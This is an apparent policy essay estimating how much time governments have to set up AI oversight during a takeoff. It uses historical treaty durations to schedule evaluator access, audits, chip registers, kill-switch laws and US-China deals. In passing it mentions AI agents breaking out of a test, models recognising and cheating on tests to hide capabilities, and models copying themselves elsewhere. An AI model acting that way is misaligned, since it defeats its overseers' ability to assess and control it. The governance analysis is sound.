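Talks might go faster when fewer countries take part. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, examined 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 and found that talks lasted longer when more countries took part and when the countries came from different regions. The cases in the table fit this pattern less well. Three governments took nearly five years to agree on a partial test ban, while dozens agreed on the Montreal Protocol after nine months of formal talks, though they had argued about CFCs for years before that.

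The number of participants who can block the result seems to matter more. Many could do so under the Comprehensive Test Ban's rule for entry into force, but few could under the Montreal Protocol's. Who makes the first proposal may matter too. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied 168 negotiations and found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects were shorter.

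The Partial Test Ban became possible when negotiators dropped whatever they could not agree to verify, which is a common solution. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, examined 128 arms control agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 and found no oversight for 40% of the regulated weapons. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention kept their inspections, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took only three years to negotiate.

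Verification seems to slow the writing of a treaty more than its ratification. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) used the same collection of agreements to study why some countries sign treaties but don't ratify them. The number of verification mechanisms in a treaty had no significant connection with the gap between signatures and ratifications. If anything, the gap was slightly smaller for treaties with more mechanisms. The strength of a treaty's obligations may matter more than its verification. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, which covers 1976 to 2020, finds that states were slower to join treaties with stronger obligations.

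The most thorough verification has mostly been between two evenly matched rivals. The three strictest treaties by the Alva Myrdal Centre's scoring are all between Washington and Moscow. Two cut long-range nuclear weapons and one banned medium-range missiles. Each side had as much to hide as the other and as much reason to inspect. Khrushchev had refused inspectors when the Soviet Union was behind, so parity may be a better explanation than any change in inspection technology for why his successors accepted them.

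Commercial interests have helped some measures and hindered others. DuPont came to support limits on CFCs, nuclear operators feared paying for one another's accidents, and AI companies supported the Illinois law. Industry opposition helped to defeat SB 1047 and to keep chip rental legal. Yet the American accounting firms had strong reasons to oppose Sarbanes-Oxley, and they lost within five weeks of WorldCom's admission that it had misstated its accounts. The encryption contest was slow even though no industry opposed it.

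The best single explanation for a response's speed is whether anyone who could block it expected to lose much from it. Khrushchev could block inspections, so the test ban left them out. China could keep American inspectors away from its auditors, but gave way when it had more to lose by refusing. After WorldCom, accountants still stood to lose from reform but could no longer block it. When nobody blocked a response, its speed depended on whether a plan was ready. Responses can also be delayed because they need research that nobody has done yet, as the encryption standards were.

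### Two further cases

This explanation was fitted to cases whose outcomes were already known, so it should be tested on other cases. Two useful ones are the United Nations Charter, which was negotiated quickly, and the inspection protocol for biological weapons, which collapsed.

Fifty countries finished the UN Charter at a conference in San Francisco from 25 April to 26 June 1945. In a short research note, van der Merwe and Hadshar trace the American planning back to 1939. Starting in 1942, a State Department subcommittee met 45 times in nine months, and President Roosevelt had a first draft in March 1943. By the end of that year, the draft included a small security council, an assembly of all members, a secretariat and a court. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China settled most of the remaining questions at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in 1944. The final text followed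 ten months later, and the Security Council first met in January 1946.

The planners also worked to win over those who could have blocked the UN Charter. Republican senators had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, so Roosevelt and Truman gave leading Republicans major roles in the negotiations. The State Department sent the Dumbarton Oaks proposals to more than 1.25 million people. The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. The great powers had little reason to object, because each permanent member of the Security Council got a veto over its decisions.

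All of this fits the explanation, but it is an easy test because a world war had just killed tens of millions of people and the main negotiators were allies who had won it. The veto that made the Charter acceptable has also let any permanent member block council action against itself. Van der Merwe and Hadshar note that the text has hardly changed since 1945, so a concession made in a hurry can last a long time.

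Governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 in about three years, by Bennett's count, and it has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Such a scandal ought to open a policy window. By 1993 a group of scientists had also reviewed possible ways to check compliance, and two years later members began negotiating a protocol to add inspections.

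By the spring of 2001 the chairman had a complete draft of about 200 pages. In July the United States rejected it. American officials said that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and American defence programmes. The talks collapsed. That autumn somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. In December the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate.

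The protocol failed despite having a scandal and a draft behind it, which suggests that these two things are not enough. Its failure fits the explanation about blocking, although a blocker is easy to identify after talks have failed. A forecaster in 1995 would have had to predict that the United States would refuse, even though President Clinton's government supported the negotiations. The talks lasted long enough for a different president to take office. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn of the same danger for treaties when a long time passes between signature and ratification.

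A rival explanation would have predicted the failure from the technology alone. Bennett relies on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how widely a technology is used and how hard it is to tell its civilian uses from its military ones. When a technology is widely used and the two are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to see a great deal to be sure of anything, and what they see is likely to include secrets unrelated to the treaty. Bennett calls this combination a "dead-zone" of arms control. The biological convention is the only treaty he lists there, and it has no way to verify compliance. He thinks AI may end up there too.

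This explanation overlaps with the one about blocking, since it gives a reason why a government with nothing illegal to hide might still expect to lose from inspections. A possible remedy is to inspect something narrower, which is the reasoning behind proposals to count AI chips instead of examining everything people do with AI.

### Few cases and flexible dates

Sixteen rows are too few to separate six explanations, especially when the same cases tend to have several of the features at once. Most of the cases are also successes, so the table may understate how often such efforts fail. Suppose governments open ten sets of talks, of which five produce a treaty in three years and five never finish. A list of the resulting treaties would show an average of three years, even though new talks would have only an even chance of ever producing a treaty.

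Published comparisons of treaties often favor those that succeeded. Bennett examined ten treaties out of 35 and chose them partly for their success. Knowledge Ecology International, which was campaigning for a copyright treaty at the time, found that governments generally negotiated the texts of such agreements in less than four years, but it counted only successful negotiations. A count like that would leave out the Doha round of world trade talks, which had been running for over a decade when Moser and Rose wrote about it. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* offers a better starting point because its dataset covers all the arms control agreements proposed since 1945, including those that never entered into force.

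The start date is even more open to interpretation. Bennett dates the official start of the Partial Test Ban negotiations to 1962, so they last a little over a year, but counting from the Geneva talks of 1958 gives nearly five. He counts eight years for the Chemical Weapons Convention, where the table has twelve. The table shows a 65-year wait after the gas attack of 1915 because it treats a ban on making chemical weapons as the response needed. If a ban on using them was enough, governments responded in ten years, with the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

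Whether governments look slow or fast in responding to AI depends on the starting date, so someone can argue either case using only true statements. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and California's law both took effect more than ten years after Bostrom's 2014 book, but less than four years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

Larger samples exist for the stage between adopting a treaty and bringing it into force. Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, measured how long this stage took for 31 European members across 61 environmental treaties. The average was 4.2 years, with 2.5 years for treaties on the atmosphere and 5.2 for those on rivers and seas. The communist countries of eastern Europe were hardly any faster than the European Community, although their parliaments were compliant. Korula suggests that rival interests within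 the bureaucracy slowed them down.

A treaty can enter into force long before the average member has ratified it, because many treaties need only a few ratifications. In a table of 50 agreements, Knowledge Ecology International gives a median time to entry into force of 3.6 years for those on intellectual property and 1.9 years for the rest. By either measure, the Partial Test Ban's eleven weeks are too exceptional to plan on repeating.

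Agreements that expire may be quicker to negotiate. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) found that, in a random sample of agreements on different subjects, those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. This makes sense, because a government risks less by signing something temporary. But some of the difference may come from the subjects, since governments probably choose short terms for less important matters. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, which may have made it easier for countries without nuclear weapons to accept.

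### Whether fast responses work

These durations don't show whether a response achieved anything. The broadest evidence on that is a review by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues, whose title gives the result: *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, Poirier writes on the Democracy Without Borders website. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects quantitatively and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones.

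*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security showed no measurable benefit overall. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Transparency, complaint procedures and oversight made no detectable difference. Effects were larger when researchers measured them from the signing of a treaty than from later legal stages, which suggests that negotiations themselves can change what governments do before the treaty binds them.

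The result is weaker evidence about security treaties than it seems. The easiest way to measure a treaty's effect is to compare countries that joined with countries that didn't, and that comparison fails when nearly everyone joins, as with the ozone treaties. It also fails when a treaty prevents a war or an arms race, since nobody can observe one that didn't happen. The review excluded agreements between only two countries, so its result doesn't cover the American and Soviet missile treaties. Finding no measurable effect in a few dozen uneven studies is a reason to doubt that inspections work, but it is far from proof that they are useless.

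Quick promises deserve at least as much doubt as treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite an assessment that found AI companies had kept, on average, 53% of the voluntary commitments they made to the White House. The cases also fit the finding about enforcement, since trade penalties backed the ozone treaty and the threat of a trading ban opened China's audit firms to inspection.

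## Which actions fit into five, seven or ten years

A response that works still has to arrive in time. A government that knows how long an action takes, and when it has to be working, can calculate the last day on which to begin:

*latest start = date by which the action must work − lead time*

If audits have to be running by the end of year four and take three years to set up, legislators have to start by the end of year one. The lead times come from the cases already timed. The deadline is harder to choose, because it can fall well before the takeoff ends.

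### Why the deadline comes early

Rivals are more likely to agree to share power while neither knows which of them will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a government should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power after superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of it, but that once a government has won, it has no reason to share. A deal gets harder even before anyone wins, because a country that gives itself a 60% chance of winning might accept a guaranteed 70% share but would probably refuse it once its chance had risen to 95%.

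Violations also become easier to hide as algorithms improve, because training runs need fewer chips and inspectors who start late have to search for much smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips on the first day would need about 11,000 after two years and 1,200 after four.

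Meanwhile people come to depend on AI. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, that a simultaneous failure at the main AI providers could bring down banking, healthcare and food distribution. Ordering those providers to switch off would do the same damage. Companies might therefore take the threat of a shutdown order seriously in year one but doubt by year six that any minister would dare to carry it out.

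For these reasons, the schedule below requires every action to be working by the middle of the takeoff.

### The schedule

The last three columns give the latest each action can start, in years from the first day of the takeoff. A minus sign means work has to begin before the takeoff.

| Action | Lead time | Source of the lead time | Five-year takeoff | Seven-year takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
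| Evaluator access | 1 year | UK AI Security Institute | +1.5 | +2.5 | +4 |
| Reporting law | 2 years | California's SB 53 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +3 |
| Chip register | 2 years | Estimate | +0.5 | +1.5 | +3 |
| Mandatory audits | 3 years | American audits of internal controls | −0.5 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Licensing of models | 3.5 years | First EU standard for high-risk AI | −1 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Narrow two-country deal | 5 years | Partial Test Ban | −2.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
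| New chip features | 6 years | Estimate, for nine-tenths of compute | −3.5 | −2.5 | −1 |
| Broad inspected treaty | 8 years | Nuclear inspection | −5.5 | −4.5 | −3 |

The figure for licensing is the least reliable, because none of the cases is a licensing system for AI. A regulator can't license a model without a standard for what is safe enough, so the table uses the time Europe took to write its first such standard, on the assumption that legislators pass the law in the meantime.

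The six years for new chip features are in the middle of the published estimates. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that adding them to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of roughly four to eight years. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to five years.

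If governments waited until a five-year takeoff began, they would have time only for evaluator access, reporting laws and chip registers, and they would have to start on the last two within six months. In a seven-year takeoff, they would also have time for audits and licensing, though they would have to start on licensing on the first day. In a ten-year takeoff, they would also have time for the narrow deal if they started on it on the first day. They would have to start on new chips and a broad treaty before the takeoff began, even if it lasted ten years.

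The deadline for each action is the midpoint of the takeoff, so each extra year of takeoff extends it by only six months. A government that learned the takeoff would last ten years instead of five would gain two and a half years for each action, which is less than the lead time of an audit.

### Moving the deadline

Not everyone will accept the midpoint. Someone who mainly fears AI that improves itself without supervision would want rules in place before that becomes possible, perhaps a third of the way through. Someone who cares about how much AI can do, and expects progress to bunch near the end as in Gan's model, could wait until five-sixths of the time had passed, when capability would be halfway to its final level. And some measures, such as rules for sharing the wealth from superintelligence, might not have to work until the end. Here is the seven-year takeoff under each view:

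| Action | Must work after 2 years 4 months | After 5 years 10 months | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator access | +1.3 | +4.8 | +6 |
| Reporting law or chip register | +0.3 | +3.8 | +5 |
| Mandatory audits | −0.7 | +2.8 | +4 |
| Licensing of models | −1.2 | +2.3 | +3.5 |
| Narrow two-country deal | −2.7 | +0.8 | +2 |
| New chip features | −3.7 | −0.2 | +1 |
| Broad inspected treaty | −5.7 | −2.2 | −1 |

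Evaluator access, reporting laws and registers fit any of the deadlines. The broad treaty fits only a ten-year takeoff, and only if it doesn't need to start working until late in the takeoff. The choice of deadline matters most for the actions in between. Depending on the deadline, a narrow diplomatic deal would come almost three years late or two years early.

The lead times could be wrong too. Illinois needed nine months for a reporting law, with two finished laws to copy. The last round of the 1963 test ban, from Harriman's arrival in Moscow to entry into force, took less than three months. If the United States and China had an agreed draft and both wanted it, they could begin the final round as late as three years and three months into a seven-year takeoff and still finish by the midpoint. But the 1963 round was short because the negotiators had already spent years failing to agree, so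 a government that plans on three months is assuming that someone else has already done the earlier work.

### Inspectors first

Governments would be making a mistake if they neglected everything else to work on the broad treaty, even though its latest possible start date comes first in the schedule. Negotiations can't progress until rival governments want a treaty, and in most of these takeoffs it would miss the deadline anyway. Chip features also have a long lead time, but engineers have no reason to wait because they can begin without the consent of the Chinese or US government.

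Governments get more from building up inspection first: trained evaluators, a register of chips and legal protection for whistleblowers. These can be set up quickly, and they shorten later steps, since an audit law needs auditors and a deal with China needs people who can count chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, unlike the monitoring devices. Scher and Thiergart would also start early on the trusted data centre that inspectors need for rerunning logged work. Building one might take years of collaboration, because each government would have to be sure nobody had tampered with the chips.

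American progress so far is modest. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to models up to 30 days before wider release, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The White House finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Access 30 days before release is also late for a model that the company has already been using internally for months.

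### Standby powers

A standby power is a legal power that a legislature creates in advance and officials may use only when a stated condition is met. The legislative debate, which is the slow part, therefore takes place before the emergency.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to cut off foreign users' access to two Anthropic models because it thought their safeguards were too weak. It lifted the order about three weeks later, according to the German broadcaster DW. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) complains that officials had no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a shutdown that affected users around the world. Lieu is a Democratic congressman from California with a computer science degree, and he is promoting a bill. The existing law arguably worked, since the department got what it wanted, but the company chose to comply and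 officials could describe the danger as foreign access. Export law would be a poor fit for a model that was dangerous in the hands of Americans, or one that was operating out of control inside its developer's own network.

Lieu and a Texas Republican, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, about a week after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test. The bill would require frontier developers to maintain the technical ability to slow or shut off their most powerful systems. If a model posed a catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Homeland Security could, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, order a slowdown, or a shutdown if no lesser measure would be enough. Lieu cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring the off switch, but Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported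 that lawmakers had no consensus on a federal framework for AI.

Other countries have the same gap. In Britain, a Labour MP proposed emergency powers to turn off data centres or AI systems, and 11 MPs backed the proposal, according to TechRound. Australia has an emergency framework for critical infrastructure, but The Strategist, a security policy journal, points out that it doesn't treat frontier AI computing as a separate source of risk, so nobody would have clear authority to respond.

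The hard part of such a law is defining the condition that triggers it. If the condition is just "catastrophic risk", a minister has to decide during a crisis whether it qualifies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests tying the response to tests. Developers would announce in advance which dangerous abilities they test for, what result would trigger a stronger response, and what they would then do. They would repeat the tests at set intervals. This trigger fails if the test misses a dangerous ability, and models increasingly recognise tests, so they could hide what they can do. A sensible law would probably be triggered by either a failed test or a real incident, so that it would still take effect if a model cheated on the test and later caused an incident.

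The law also has to define how the power ends. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes this point about pauses, arguing that somebody has to specify what triggers one, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Without such rules, a president could keep a disfavoured company switched off. An order that lapsed after thirty days unless a court extended it would limit the damage.

No kill switch would cover every AI model. As drafted, the American bill excludes open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, and a domestic order would not stop a model in another country or one that had already copied itself elsewhere. A kill switch is still worth having, because a law that might take two years to pass through ordinary legislative debate could then be used in an afternoon.

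### Narrow agreements that can tighten

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding coordination between the United States and China is nearly impossible at present, and recommend drafting "off-the-shelf" treaties that governments could adopt after a crisis. Chatham House proposes building these treaties from separate modules, with a way to amend them, and having existing bodies enforce them where possible. It also proposes that governments agree on the substance first and sign a treaty later, when politics allows.

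Such a draft should start narrow. A cap on the largest training runs, a count of chips and a duty to report escaped agents would give inspectors something they can check with existing methods. The draft should also include a procedure for tightening its terms, because negotiators won't have another five years to work out a new deal. An adjustment under the ozone treaty took at least fourteen to sixteen months from proposal to effect. At that pace, a deal that took effect at the midpoint of the takeoff could be adjusted twice in a five-year takeoff, two or possibly three times in a seven-year one, and about four times in a ten-year one.

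A short takeoff leaves time for few rounds of negotiation, so the first agreement has to include the specific duties that a framework convention would leave to a later protocol. It also ought to tighten automatically, with a cap that falls each year unless members vote to hold it.

### The case against early rules

Opponents of early rules say that such rules will target the wrong risks, and the training-compute thresholds in the EU's and California's laws are a good example. Developers have since learned to make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer each time it answers. A model could therefore stay below the threshold in training and still do dangerous things in use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes. One participant in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, said that the AI Act took several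 years to draft and many people still thought it was rushed and too early.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's law, calls this an evidence dilemma. The dilemma is much the same as Collingridge's, and the report, like Amodei, defends reporting laws as a way to resolve it.

The objection applies most to detailed duties and least to inspectors. A team of evaluators can switch from biological weapons to runaway agents within months without anyone amending a statute, but a licensing rule that specifies forty tests is harder to change. This is another reason to take the flexible actions first, although inspectors can also fail to adapt, as nuclear inspectors did before 1991.

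I would rather require legislators to review early rules, with each rule staying in force until a new one replaces it, than let the rules expire on a fixed date. A three-year limit would also force a review, but in a seven-year takeoff the law would expire twice, each time giving companies a chance to block its renewal. Keeping the old rules in force means some bad ones last longer. That seems better than a gap in the middle of the takeoff, but someone who thinks the early rules will mostly be bad should reach the opposite conclusion.

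### Whether AI could shorten the lead times

All these lead times come from institutions run by people, and AI might speed up parts of their work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI diplomats that could find deals people miss. Two governments could give their secrets to AI delegates, which would negotiate with each other, output only the agreed deal and forget the rest. But according to the same paper, new institutions and treaties would probably still take years to negotiate, and even superintelligence might not speed up those negotiations much.

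The amount saved depends on how much of the lead time is work and how much is waiting for somebody to agree:

*new lead time = time spent waiting for consent + other work ÷ speed-up*

If research and drafting take up two of the three and a half years needed for licensing, and AI does that work four times as fast, the lead time falls to two years. In a five-year takeoff, work on licensing could then start as late as six months after the takeoff begins, instead of a year before it. If a broad treaty also requires two years of research and drafting, the same speedup cuts its lead time only from eight years to six and a half, which still misses the midpoint of all three takeoffs. The negotiations that led to the 1963 test-ban treaty took nearly five years, and AI that drafted ten times as fast would have shortened them by nine days.

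A bill in Massachusetts has the same problem on a smaller scale. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the state Senate passed a provision in July 2026 that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The provision is part of an economic development bill, and the House version doesn't include it. Six legislators have had the task of reconciling the two versions since 30 July. A chatbot could draft a compromise in a minute, but the legislators would still have to be willing to compromise. If they don't finish by 5 January 2027, the bill dies.

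Monitoring is more promising because an AI system could read a data centre's records and tell the other government only whether they showed a violation. That might have eased Khrushchev's worry about what inspectors would see. But both governments would have to trust the system, even though one of them, or a company in one of their countries, would probably have built it.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that carry out a government's instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. If this worked, governments could comply almost automatically. But each government would need proof that its rival was running only agents with this restriction. To get that proof, it would have to inspect the rival's computers, which the rival already objected to.

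Officials may also be slow to use the AI available to them. Procurement rules and worries about data privacy can keep advanced AI out of government offices, and ministers might distrust advice they dislike. Governments can cheaply fix the procurement and privacy problems now. Companies that oppose a rule won't be slowed by procurement rules, so AI may speed up their lobbying before it speeds up the work of government.

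### A late or ignored warning

The schedule assumes that governments start on time. Most of the governments in the earlier cases started years after the first warning, and there are already signs of the same delay with AI. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Scientific American reported that sceptics saw the warning as business strategy. One computer scientist accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train". The warning could be true even if the sceptics were right about the motive.

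If governments wait for a disaster before acting, the lead time for each action starts on the date of the disaster. If that is the end of year two, a ten-year takeoff leaves three years before the midpoint, enough for everything down to mandatory audits. A seven-year takeoff leaves eighteen months, enough for evaluator access. A five-year takeoff leaves six months, so only powers and arrangements that already exist would help.

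A disaster can make governments act very quickly when such powers already exist. Baker and colleagues cite the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example of rivals cooperating quickly. Seventeen days after the attacks, the UN Security Council required every member state to make the financing of terrorism a crime. The council needed no new treaty, because the UN Charter of 1945 already allowed it to bind all members. It could in principle do the same for AI, but the United States and China each have a veto, so it could adopt only measures that both already wanted.

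Wilkinson and colleagues, who put most of their hopes in a crisis, concede that crises have not reliably produced good governance, citing the disjointed response to COVID-19. A disaster might also push governments in the wrong direction. The US government might accept limits if an American model caused the disaster, but race harder if a Chinese model did.

### If the takeoff has already begun

Some of the time may already have passed. Anthropic says its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company admits that lines of code overstate the gain, and that people were still better at choosing what to work on. Programming is also only one kind of cognitive work. Still, a "modest share" is a low threshold, and it is reasonable to ask what happens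 if AI reached it at the start of 2025.

The midpoints would then fall in July 2027 for a five-year takeoff, July 2028 for a seven-year one and January 2030 for a ten-year one. California's reporting law is already in force, so it is in time for all three. The Illinois audits begin in January 2028, six months after the five-year midpoint and six months before the seven-year one. A chip register started in January 2027 would be ready two years later, in time only for the ten-year midpoint. Licensing would be ready six months after the ten-year midpoint.

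If formal talks on a narrow deal opened in January 2027 and moved at the pace of the test ban, they would produce a working agreement around the end of 2031. If the takeoff began in 2025, that is almost two years past the midpoint of a ten-year takeoff and the very end of a seven-year one. New chip features would reach nine-tenths of compute in January 2033. An agreement between the United States and China can therefore arrive in time only if the talks move faster than the historical pace, if some quicker measure slows AI first, or if the deal is narrow enough for the two sides to use inspectors and methods they already have.

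If the takeoff starts in 2027 instead, every date moves back by two years. Nobody can tell from the available evidence which start date is right, and two years is about as long as a reporting law takes.

### A takeoff of one or two years

Many forecasters expect a takeoff too short for any of these actions. To finish by the midpoint of a two-year takeoff, a government would have to start work on a testing institute on the first day. It would have to start on a reporting law one year before the takeoff began, on mandatory audits two years before and on a broad treaty seven years before. In a one-year takeoff, it would have to start even the institute six months before the takeoff began.

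The only actions left are those that somebody prepared in advance. Within days, the Commerce Department could issue another order like the one in June. Evaluators who already had offices inside the companies could keep working, and METR showed that a willing company can admit new ones within about a month. Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as a government let them in. Investigators could interview employees. The American and Chinese presidents could use their hotline if officials had finished setting it up, and could sign a draft agreement if diplomats had written one.

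Governments will have to choose what to do before they know how long the takeoff will last. A government that prepares for a two-year takeoff will train evaluators and pass a standby law early, and it would need both even if the takeoff lasted ten years. If it plans for ten years and the takeoff lasts two, its treaty will be unfinished. This is a reason to take the quick actions now, whatever one believes about takeoff speed, but not to drop the slow ones. Domestic evaluators and kill switches can't reach a secret project in another country, and the only actions on the list that would deal with one have lead times of five years or more.
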